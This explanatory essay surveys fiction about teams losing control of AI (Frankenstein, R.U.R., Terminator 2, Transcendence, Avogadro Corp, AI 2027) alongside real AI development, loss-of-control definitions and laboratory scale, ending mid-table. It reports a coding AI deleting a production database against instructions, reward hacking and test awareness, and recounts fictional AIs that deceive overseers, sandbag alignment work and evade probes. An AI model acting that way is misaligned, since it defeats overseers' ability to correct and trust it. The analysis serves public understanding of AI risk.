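# AI research teams and loss of control over advanced AI in fiction

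## What these stories are about and how advanced AI is really built

Many novels, films and short stories about artificial intelligence (AI) share one plot. A few people build an intelligent machine in a project that they keep secret or that few outsiders understand. The machine is more capable than they expected. They misjudge it, or judge it correctly and carry on anyway, and by the end they can no longer direct it, change it or switch it off. Writers were telling versions of this story more than a century before the first electronic computer.

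The usual starting point is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a student secretly assembles a living creature, abandons it, and loses his family and friends to its revenge. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", a factory makes artificial labourers who revolt. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor gives his robot the face of a young woman the workers trust, and it incites them to wreck the machines that keep their city running.

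From the 1960s the machine was usually a computer, often a military one. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), satellites link up the world's telephone network, which becomes conscious and stops responding to its engineers. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a team gives a defence computer control of a nuclear arsenal and cannot take it back. HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew before the last astronaut disconnects it. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) nearly starts a nuclear war while playing what it treats as a game. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet launches a nuclear war.

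In the 2010s and 2020s, people working on or close to AI began writing these stories themselves. The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a secret team inside a company that uses its AI to take over the world. The team keeps control of its AI, but everyone else loses out. In Gwern Branwen's online story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022), a routine experiment produces a model that escapes onto the internet. *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows an invented company month by month through an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI leads to ever faster progress.

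### Scenario fiction and the wider genre

These recent works are scenario fiction, meaning stories that show how their writers think events could really go. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that ordinary science fiction is made mainly to entertain, and that the needs of the narrative can override what would happen in a real society. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, for example, forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. Some readers have taken the Laws for a design proposal, and a US Navy report refers to them. But Asimov needed them to go wrong. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, explains in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that there would be no story if the Laws worked perfectly.

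A scenario writer wants readers to believe that each step could follow from the one before, usually in order to change what a company or a government does. Readers can therefore criticize a scenario by naming a step that would fail or a date that looks too early, which nobody would bother to do with *The Terminator*. Regulators now ask for something similar. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI must work out the pathways by which a serious risk from their model could come about.

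Stories written for a serious purpose can still be vague. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios about losing control of AI. They counted a passage only if it narrated in detail the events that led to the outcome, or argued in detail how an AI could cause it. They found 40, and only 12 of those described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, but this share may overstate how common extinction is in such scenarios, because its economic damage is easier to estimate than that of a vaguer disaster.

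Scholars who describe the genre as a whole have to work from a sample, and how they choose it affects what they find. Osawa and colleagues worked with a professional association, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan. They held online discussions with 15 of its experts, then chose six critics and a writer from that group and agreed on selection rules with them in a half-day meeting. The experts were to cover different periods and media, include works with a large social impact, and look for unusual machines, choosing the original when several were similar. The resulting list had 115 fictional AI systems from works dated 1912 to 2019, most of them novels. The researchers scored each system on traits such as friendliness, learning, language, human shape and connection to a network, then used a clustering procedure on the scores to group the systems into four types.

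| Type | Systems | Average year of the works | What is typical | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 1979 | Human shape, fluent language, consciousness | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 1981 | A conscious vehicle or tool that works with people | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 1994 | Broad abilities, tied into networks, less bodily presence | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 1978 | One narrow job, little language or learning | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

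HAL is classed as a buddy because the types are based on what a machine is like, regardless of what it later does to the crew. Stories about losing control appear in several of the four types. The experts were looking for variety, so the 40% share of humanlike machines in their list may not match what people actually read or watch. The list also draws 107 of its 115 systems from Japanese or American works, a bias the researchers acknowledge.

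On the builders the study has little to offer. Osawa and colleagues did record how many people or organisations stood behind each AI, but they concluded that the answers did not fit well on a numerical scale, and the scores did not separate the four types. (A Cambridge study of AI scientists in film, which belongs to the next section, looks at the makers directly.)

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, sorted themes instead of machines. They surveyed 300 works, non-fiction among them, and arranged what they found in four pairs, each a hope with the fear that shadows it:

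- much longer lives, and the loss of one's identity;
- freedom from work, and becoming redundant;
- machines that satisfy every desire, and people who no longer need each other;
- power over others, and an uprising by the machines that supplied it.

In their account, control links each hope to its fear. The builder plot ends in the fourth fear, but its characters often begin with a hope paired with a different fear. In *R.U.R.*, for example, the factory promises freedom from work.

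The following sections cover works that show people building AI, so the selection is not a random sample of science fiction. Most stories about AI begin when the machine already exists, and many of those are cheerful, so how often the builders fail in these works is not evidence about the genre as a whole.

### How laboratories make a current model

A laboratory here means an organisation that builds advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or a unit within one. Its staff's work bears little resemblance to Frankenstein's, or to the programming assumed in most computer stories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice.

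In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A modern AI model is a very large network of simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. The model produces an output, and the algorithm measures how far it is from the target and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is a little closer.

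The first round of training uses text, and often images and sound as well. Staff gather a vast collection from the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train the model on the rest. A language model practises predicting the next fragment of text, over and over. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and by early 2026 developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it has only been trained to continue a text.

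In the second round, developers train the model on tasks. They show it examples of good answers, and they also let it try things and reward the attempts that succeed. The reward can come from people who judge the answers or from an automatic check. If a model makes ten attempts at a programming problem and three pass the tests, the algorithm shifts the weights to make attempts like those three more likely. Through this kind of practice, models have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Developers choose what to reward but don't specify how to solve the problem, and they then have to find out what the model has learned.

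Developers therefore test models during training as well as after it. Some tests measure skill, and others look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or attacks on computer systems. Companies that have signed the EU code promise lighter checks throughout development and a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the European market, with outside evaluators in many cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in use, and models had become more likely to recognise that they were being tested. They had also become better at reward hacking, or finding shortcuts that score well without doing what the test was meant to measure.

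A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To make a product, engineers surround it with other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access. They can also connect it to tools and run it in a loop, so that it plans a step, carries it out with a browser or a code editor, reads the result and plans again. This combination is called an agent, and it can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision.

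A company can use such a system internally before, or without, offering it to anyone else. Outsiders know least about this stage, and most of the builder plot takes place during it, since the fictional machine has generally begun to act before the public learns that it exists. There are two main ways to release a system. The company may keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, so it can still withdraw access. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

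Updates continue after release. Films like to show a switch and a first word, and real development has no equivalent moment.

### Loss of control and misalignment

Loss of control, the last element of the plot, has become a regulatory term, and official definitions differ on how severe a situation must be to qualify.

One definition of loss of control comes from the EU code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, uses the term for the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems must be operating outside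 anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two definitions with a real incident. A coding AI wiped a company's entire production database, the live data behind its service, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The event arguably counts as loss of control under the EU wording, because the user had failed to direct the system reliably. It does not count under the report's definition, because people regained control without difficulty. They used the report's 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control" and left it unclear whether a very hard recovery would still qualify. The summary of the 2026 edition keeps that phrase, but the fuller definition now includes cases where control can be regained at extreme cost.

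Colossus easily meets both definitions. HAL clearly meets the European one, but whether it meets the other depends on whether "extremely costly" refers to the crew or to humanity, since an astronaut disconnects HAL only after most of the crew are dead. Here, loss of control has the broader sense that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. This definition doesn't depend on the size of the damage, for which Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control is great damage that they can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

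The stories and the research literature also differ on speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a quick, open takeover from a slow accumulation of weaknesses that leads to the same outcome. It also distinguishes cases where an AI actively undermines its overseers from cases where people simply stop overseeing it. The builder plot nearly always shows a quick takeover by an AI that actively undermines its overseers. In *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology expects a real loss of control to be gradual at first and sudden only later, unlike the overnight disaster familiar from Hollywood.

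*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that most writers on the subject never explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and have long been able to. The definition is useful for thinking about a society that comes to depend on AI, but less useful for a story about five engineers who lose control of a computer.

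Misalignment is a different idea, though people often confuse the two. A system is misaligned when it pursues something that conflicts with what its builders, its users or society intended. This can happen in two well-studied ways. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate. Second, a model may learn the wrong goal from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither case involves malice or a wish for freedom, the motives that films tend to give AI.

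Misalignment alone does not amount to loss of control either. The agent that missed the coin threatened nobody. To cause the severe outcomes the report describes, a system would need the ability to undermine its overseers, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it enough access to do so. As Stix and colleagues point out, an accident could also do great damage without any misalignment, so a perfectly aligned AI would not remove the danger entirely.

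The evidence on how close current systems come to causing a loss of control keeps changing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) reports growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control, but judges them still insufficient for an actual loss of control. It bases that judgement on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025. The Consensus also treats early signs of highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern, and names Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, as the kind of system that needs continuous monitoring.

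## Who builds the machine: lone geniuses, small teams and real laboratories

Osawa and colleagues learned little about the people who make fictional AI. Four researchers at the University of Cambridge learned more by cataloguing the makers themselves. They carried out the first large-scale count of AI scientists on screen to find out how often films show women building AI.

Cave, Dihal and colleagues, in *Who Makes AI?* (2023), started with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. AI features in 142 of these, released between 1920 and 2020, and 86 of the 142 clearly show or mention somebody who makes it. The researchers counted 116 makers in the 86 films: 88 men; 7 women; 10 male robots, aliens, animals or AIs; 9 corporations with a man in charge; one female alien; and an emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie* (2017).

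By this count 8% of the makers are female, compared with 22% of real AI professionals at the time. The earliest is Frau Farbissina in the spy comedy *Austin Powers* (1997). Of the nine female makers, three work under a man, one is the wife of a male genius and one is the daughter of another.

The researchers classed 38 of the 116 makers as geniuses, all but one of them male, and 14 as child prodigies. Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man* (2008), designed a circuit board at the age of four and later in the series works out time travel in one night. In *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, the University of Cambridge's summary for the public, the team argues that such films present AI as the work of "lone male geniuses". Their figures fully support "male", but support "genius" for only about one maker in three. The study did not measure how many people work on each machine,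 so it provides no evidence for or against "lone".

Companies turn up about as often as geniuses do. In 32 of the 86 films a corporation produces the AI, and in 10 of those 32 no individual scientist is identified as the person in charge. In a separate count, the military produces it in 10 films. A film can have both a genius and a company, as in *Ex Machina* (2014), where Nathan owns the search engine firm that pays for his private laboratory. The average of 1.35 makers per film counts only identified makers, so it doesn't measure team size. The study also leaves out novels and online stories, which can have larger casts than a two-hour film, and it has no figures on how often the makers lose control.

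Meyer, Cserer and Schmidt (2013) did look for teams in a neighbouring genre. In *Frankenstein 2.0*, they sorted the scientists in 35 films about engineered life, including *Jurassic Park* and *Blade Runner*, by how independently they work. They expected company scientists to have replaced the mad professor. They found eight scientists working for themselves, eight cases of employees who follow their own plans, often in secret, ten of employees who do what the employer wants, and 11 research teams. The team members carry out orders and often go unnamed, and where one comes forward, the rest stay in the background. If AI films work the same way, the 116 makers are only the prominent characters, and the staff who work with them were not counted.

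That leaves 56 films, or 39% of those with AI, in which nobody who made the machine clearly appears or gets a mention. Scholars had already complained about this in the summer of 2020, when Chubb, Reed and Cowling, for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), asked 25 academics who study AI and its future which stories dominate and which are missing. Interviewees spoke of "invisible programmers", and several remarked that designers and even operators rarely appear. One, concerned about moral responsibility, compared the stories to an office where nobody can help you because the computer won't allow it. When a film leaves out whoever instructed the machine, viewers can't hold anyone responsible for what it does. Another interviewee described HAL's killings in *2001* as a specification error by whoever ranked the mission above the crew.

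These interviews are opinions about films from a small, selected group, and some of the group's other opinions now seem wrong. One member, for example, thought human-level AI was a subject for science fiction, not a realistic expectation. But their point about missing makers holds for about two films in five, according to the Cambridge count.

*The Terminator* (1984) shows none of the engineers who built Skynet, its AI. A soldier from the future explains in a few lines that a company called Cyberdyne Systems built it for the American military. In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the director, James Cameron, gave Skynet an inventor and showed him at home with his wife and son.

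### What a small cast does for a plot

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Miles Dyson, Cyberdyne's director of special projects, is a few months away from creating a revolutionary microprocessor. Sarah Connor has learned from visitors from the future that his chip will lead to Skynet, which will start a nuclear war in August 1997. She goes to his home to kill him but can't do it. The Terminator protecting her son then cuts open its own arm to prove what it is, and tells Dyson what his work will cause. Dyson agrees to destroy all of it. That night they break into his laboratory, the police shoot him, and he sets off the explosives as he dies.

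Governments and companies usually take years to decide whether to abandon a line of research, if they decide at all. In *Terminator 2*, the decision takes one evening in a family home because Miles Dyson can make it himself. Viewers can also watch him be wrong, understand his mistake and make amends, which is hard to film with a board of directors. James Cameron leaves Cyberdyne's owners and the generals who would buy Skynet almost entirely off screen.

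Focusing on one man also gives the anger a target. Sarah tells Dyson that men like him think they are creative but have no idea what it is to create a life and feel it growing inside them. Cave and colleagues use an old term for this charge, "womb envy". They counted 19 male makers who build a humanlike AI to satisfy a personal wish, such as replacing a dead relative, having an ideal lover or copying themselves. Dyson had no such wish; he was designing a chip and did not know what it would become. SlashFilm's *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* recommends the scene as compulsory viewing for the chief executives of AI companies, which shifts the blame from engineers to their employers.

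In *Transcendence* (2014), the machine is mainly the work of Will Caster, his wife Evelyn and their friend Max Waters. An anti-technology group attacks several AI laboratories on the same day, and one member shoots Will with a radioactive bullet that leaves him about a month to live. Evelyn proposes copying his mind into the computer they have been developing. Max doubts that the copy would really be Will, but the procedure goes ahead. After Will's death, the program asks to be connected to the internet. Max wants to shut it down, but Evelyn sends him away and connects it as the attackers close in. Over the next two years, it builds an underground research centre in a desert town, cures the sick and gains control of their minds.

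Evelyn and Max disagree about giving a powerful AI access to the internet, and Max leaves the room. In a larger laboratory, Evelyn would need someone to approve the connection and probably someone else to make it, and her wishes as a grieving widow would carry less weight. Because there are only three builders, the film can make the decision about containment depend on whether she can let her husband go. The audience understands why she connects the AI, even if they would have sided with Max.

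The small cast makes the story less plausible, because someone the audience already knows has to do every job. Cave and colleagues point out that the film treats Evelyn as the lesser partner. At a public lecture she introduces her husband, and an admirer who wants an autograph from "Dr Caster" ignores her, although she has a doctorate too. Yet because no other engineer is available, she goes from hostess to leading engineer, taking apart an AI system that Will developed and rebuilding it to hold his mind.

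In both films, a maker dies to destroy what they made. Dyson can do it by blowing up a building, but Will's program has spread through the world's networks by the time Evelyn acts. She infects herself with a computer virus so that the program will take in the virus when it copies her mind, and the virus shuts down modern technology along with the program.

### What destroying Cyberdyne assumes

In *Terminator 2*, the characters try to remove every copy of the knowledge that leads to Skynet. Dyson first offers to resign and destroy his own work. The Terminator answers that this isn't enough while Cyberdyne still has the technology, so they raid the company to take the damaged chip and metal arm it recovered from the first film's Terminator. After both are destroyed, the Terminator has itself lowered into molten steel, because its own chip could give another engineer the same start. The plan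 is well reasoned, but it can stop Skynet only if nobody else already has the knowledge or is about to work it out.

The assumption holds within the film because of time travel. Dyson learned how to build his processor by studying a chip from the future, and that chip exists because he built the processor, so nobody ever invented it. Cyberdyne kept the only specimen in a vault, and a rival company starting from ordinary science would have been many years behind.

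The Terminator's brain is a neural network, the kind of system described in section 1. The theory behind such networks was already public by 1991. Researchers in the field had their own journals, and computer magazines printed small examples that readers could type in and run at home. Cyberdyne's advantage over its competitors was a piece of hardware.

Later instalments undid Dyson's sacrifice. In *Terminator 3* (2003), a military software developer has obtained Cyberdyne's patents and uses them to build Skynet. In the television series *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009), a former assistant of Dyson's continues the work privately with a chess computer. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), Skynet never comes into being, but another project produces Legion, an AI for cyberwarfare that also turns on humanity. These plots are reasonable guesses about how a technology could survive the destruction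 of a laboratory. Some of the knowledge is on file elsewhere, some is in the heads of former staff, and an unrelated team may develop something similar without either. The plots prove nothing about technology, though, since the writers needed another war.

Legion is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to stop a technology at its source, because destroying everything at Cyberdyne would not have prevented it. Whether real AI resembles Legion or Dyson's chip depends on how many organisations can do the same work and how far apart they are.

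### The size and cost of a real laboratory

Real laboratories employ thousands of people. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites Anthropic's IPO filing, which shows that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story cited by Reuters in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Many of these people do not work on building models. OpenAI planned to hire in sales and product development as well as in research and engineering.

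The author lists of technical papers are a more direct measure of how many people did the work, and they have also grown. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, has eight authors. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 31. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists more than 3,000. Part of the increase comes from differences in how companies give credit, since they can list everyone who helped or only the people who led the work, but this can't plausibly explain a rise from eight to more than 3,000. A paper about one idea also needs fewer people than a product that processes text, images, sound and video and has to work for millions of customers.

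Building advanced AI now costs more than anything shown in the films. Developing a single leading system takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies have committed much larger sums to future computing. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, or roughly $170 million per employee. Most of this is for computing, and about half is due by 2030. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone*, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the investor SoftBank. OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion in cash this year, the Turkish broadcaster NTV reported in *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information.

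Most of this money pays for chips, buildings and electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the biggest site in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Colossus is also the name of the computer that the engineers in D. F. Jones's novel could not switch off.

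Costs on this scale give some support to the idea behind the raid on Cyberdyne. Very few organisations can raise such sums, so anyone who wanted to regulate or inspect advanced AI would know where to go. But if Anthropic or OpenAI closed, its suppliers would have capacity to sell to the other, and its engineers would be looking for jobs. Mint names Amazon and the chipmaker AMD among Anthropic's contractors, and Amazon also put the $50 billion into OpenAI, which plans to use AMD's chips.

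### Rivals with the same result

In October 2026 two laboratories solved the same famous problem in theoretical computer science within days of each other. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which you have a list of conditions, each mentioning three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether some choice of answers satisfies the whole list. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so adding one variable doubles the work of trying them all. Researchers had found faster methods, but even with the best of them, each new variable multiplied the work by a fixed factor. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could escape this kind of growth, meaning that for some constant *c* greater than 1, every method needs at least about *c*ⁿ steps on the hardest lists. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

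On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation produced by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The title means that the number of steps eventually grows more slowly than *c*ⁿ for every *c* above 1. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model could not have taken it from OpenAI's published proof. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

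If Sarah Connor had blown up either laboratory that September, the hypothesis would very probably still have fallen in October.

The two discoveries were not independent, because the companies' models learn from the same published mathematics and run on similar hardware, and both companies naturally try them on famous problems. This makes the companies more likely to succeed together. It is bad news for Dyson's purposes, because the knowledge both laboratories draw on exists outside their buildings.

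It is still one case, and a striking coincidence gets more attention than the results that only one laboratory reached. Two systems that can do the same mathematics may also differ a great deal at other tasks. The refutations are good evidence that two rivals had reached a similar level in one demanding field, but weaker evidence that the leading laboratories are interchangeable. We can infer little from them about a company with a tenth of the computing power.

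Commercial results suggest that leads are short more generally. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" in December 2025 and paused side projects after Google released Gemini 3. The commentator thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had fallen back relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. NTV reported that December that OpenAI had missed its sales target for the last quarter, largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, had attracted less interest than expected. Sales also depend on price and marketing, so they are a rough guide to what a model can do. But a company with a lead of several years would not have had to pause its side projects because of a competitor's new model.

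### Where a few people still matter

Anthropic has 5,300 employees, but its seven founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mint adds that any four of them can decide an ordinary question, and thezvi expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. Four people is about the size of the group in *Transcendence*, though an ordinary shareholder vote is very different from a decision about how to train a model or whether to connect it to the internet.

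Technical work can also be concentrated in a few people. Staff totals include recruiters, lawyers and salespeople. Even within research, a few people may choose the design of a new model while hundreds prepare its data, keep the chips running and test the result. A film that follows only the designers leaves out most of the staff but may still show the decisions that shaped the machine.

The transformer is the best example of a few people changing the whole field. Eight researchers described it in a paper that anyone could download, and laboratories around the world built on it. The films are therefore closer to the truth about who has the ideas than the size of real laboratories would suggest. But the transformer is also evidence against the films' assumption that an idea can stay in one place. A Sarah Connor who reached the eight researchers the day after publication would have been too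 late, and before publication she would have had no reason to look for them. Companies now publish less about their leading models, which may keep a new idea in one place for longer, but the events of October 2026 suggest that rivals can catch up without a published method.

AI itself may reduce the number of people a project needs. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint. In the third quarter, the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. OpenAI announced that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person (The Tribune, *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*). Teams there use agents to fix infrastructure problems that used to need a specialist. People still choose the research priorities and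 judge the results.

None of these figures measures research directly. An engineer who produces 45 times as much code has not made 45 times as many discoveries, and a day of an agent's work may be worth more or less than a day of a person's. But AI is clearly doing more of the work, and the companies intend to go further. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop" by having its AI improve the next AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

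So far, AI agents have not made the laboratories smaller. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period that its engineers' code output rose so steeply, and OpenAI planned to hire thousands more people. A company that can sell everything its researchers produce has good reason to keep both the people and the agents. That could change if agents also chose the experiments and judged the results, which people at OpenAI had continued to do. A handful of people could then direct a leading project, as Tegmark's Omega Team does in *Life 3.0*.

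Such a group would be as small as the casts of these films, but it could not work in one laboratory that a few explosives would destroy. It would still need computers on the scale of Colossus 2 and companies willing to supply chips and electricity.

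## Why the builders go on: rivals, money and governments

Most fictional builders get some kind of warning and keep going. Miles Dyson is an exception, giving up his life's work on the evening he learns what it will lead to. Some motives for continuing are personal. Frankenstein is proud and curious, Evelyn Caster can't let her husband go, and 19 of the male makers in the Cambridge count of films build a humanlike AI to satisfy a private wish. Other motives are structural. Customers want the machine, investors have paid for it, a rival is close behind or a war is on, and anyone who took over the project would face the same pressure.

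Imagining someone else in the same position helps to separate personal motives from outside pressure. If a stranger had taken Evelyn's place, Will's program might never have reached the internet. If the manager of a company with a full order book resigns, the next manager has the same orders to fill. Choosing better people would help against pride or grief, but it would do little about pressure from a rival. Reducing that pressure takes a law, a treaty or an agreement between competitors.

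### Full order books in *R.U.R.*

In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, six men run an island factory that makes artificial workers from a substitute for living matter. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects robots to make goods so cheap within ten years that nobody will have to work. Busman, the commercial director, is responsible for selling the robots.

In *R.U.R.*, a robot sometimes drops what it is holding, grinds its teeth and stops working. The managers treat this as a product defect, according to the summary in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Helena Glory, who has come to the island to campaign for the robots and soon marries Domin, sees it as a sign of an emerging soul.

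Ten years later the factory has sold robots all over the world. Governments have armed them, first against workers who rioted over lost jobs and then for wars, and people have almost stopped having children. Dr Gall, the head of research, explains to Helena why production continues. Universities have petitioned for lower production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering. Nobody dares to propose closing the factory, because the public is used to having robots do its work and would stone anyone who tried.

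When robots abroad begin to revolt, Domin plans to open a factory in every country and make new robots of different colours and languages, so that they will hate one another and never unite. He explains this to Helena at a point when the directors believe the revolt is over because the mail ship has arrived on time. But the ship is carrying leaflets that call on robots to kill all of humanity.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the directors argue about whose fault it is as the robots surround the house. Gall confesses that he altered some robots to make them more like people, and Helena confesses that she asked him to. That would make the disaster the result of her pity and his willingness to please her. Busman disagrees, because Gall changed only a few hundred robots, far too few to matter. He says the total number of robots doomed the company, and the directors never chose that number because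 demand controls production. Alquist, the head of construction, blames the shareholders and their dividends. Domin is offended and insists that he never worked an hour for dividends.

Busman's explanation is the most modern thing in the play, but it also suits him as a salesman. R.U.R. has no competitor. It owns the only written instructions for making robots, and after Helena burns them nobody can make another. Demand made it profitable to continue and unpopular to stop, and the shareholders might have replaced directors who turned down orders. But no other firm could have filled those orders, so stopping could still have made a difference.

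The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They then order him to rediscover the formula, but he can't, and they have already killed the scientist who might have managed it.

### A hidden aim in *Avogadro Corp*

The pressure in William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) is much smaller, and most office workers will recognise it. Its main character, David Ryan, designs an email program at the world's leading internet company, and the novel takes servers and budgets seriously. Hertling had worked at Hewlett-Packard and held several patents, according to the review site Mal Warwick on Books.

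The program, ELOPe, studies how people have responded to earlier messages and suggests wording that is more likely to get the sender what they want. If it succeeds, it will make David's career. But it uses far too many servers, and a senior manager is ready to cut it off.

David therefore gives ELOPe a hidden instruction to work on the company's own email and promote the project's survival. ELOPe begins altering emails about itself before they are delivered, so that their readers are more likely to support it. The project soon receives extra servers and programmers, and the team is thrilled. Then the team discovers that ELOPe is moving company money, reassigning staff and starting to arm itself.

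David's motive is partly structural, since any manager in his place would have faced the same cancellation, and partly personal, since most would have written a pleading memo or looked for another job. Before he acts, he gets no warning about danger, only about his budget. The first sign that something is wrong looks like good news, because he receives the servers he asked for and has little reason to find out who approved them.

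ELOPe's ambitions all come from David. He wanted the project to survive and was willing to deceive his superiors to save it, and the program pursues the same aim, also through deception. This is an ordinary sort of misalignment, in which the program does what David asked for but goes far beyond anything he would have accepted.

### Six votes to four in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the pressure to continue comes from a rival. By September 2027 an American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, an AI better at AI research than any human. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team suspects that Agent-4 is working against the company and wants to stop using it. The leadership hesitates, and someone leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. After the uproar, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether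 OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

The evidence against Agent-4 is all indirect. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, which would be odd unless Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. The staff also use probes, which look for particular kinds of thought in a model's internal activity. The probes keep signalling deception and AI takeover, sometimes while Agent-4 is working on something unrelated. In other experiments, the staff deliberately built hostile models and found that their methods could not reliably detect the hostility or train it away. But the probes often give false alarms, and the experiments show only that a hostile Agent-4 could escape detection.

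The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it any longer carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. They say the government could then protect the lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with a military strike, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and they consider both options extreme and unlikely. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

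Much of this disagreement is about how much OpenBrain would lose by shelving Agent-4 if it turned out to be loyal. The delay would be a few months, which a company without competitors could easily accept as a precaution. But DeepCent is only two months behind, so the opponents think OpenBrain would lose its lead, and with it control over the future. Stronger evidence might settle the matter, but Agent-4 is doing much of the research that could supply it and is secretly holding some of that research back.

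At this point the story splits into two versions. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

| | The committee continues | The committee slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Quick retraining removes the warning signs but not the problem | Staff cut the copies' shared memory, question them separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut them down |
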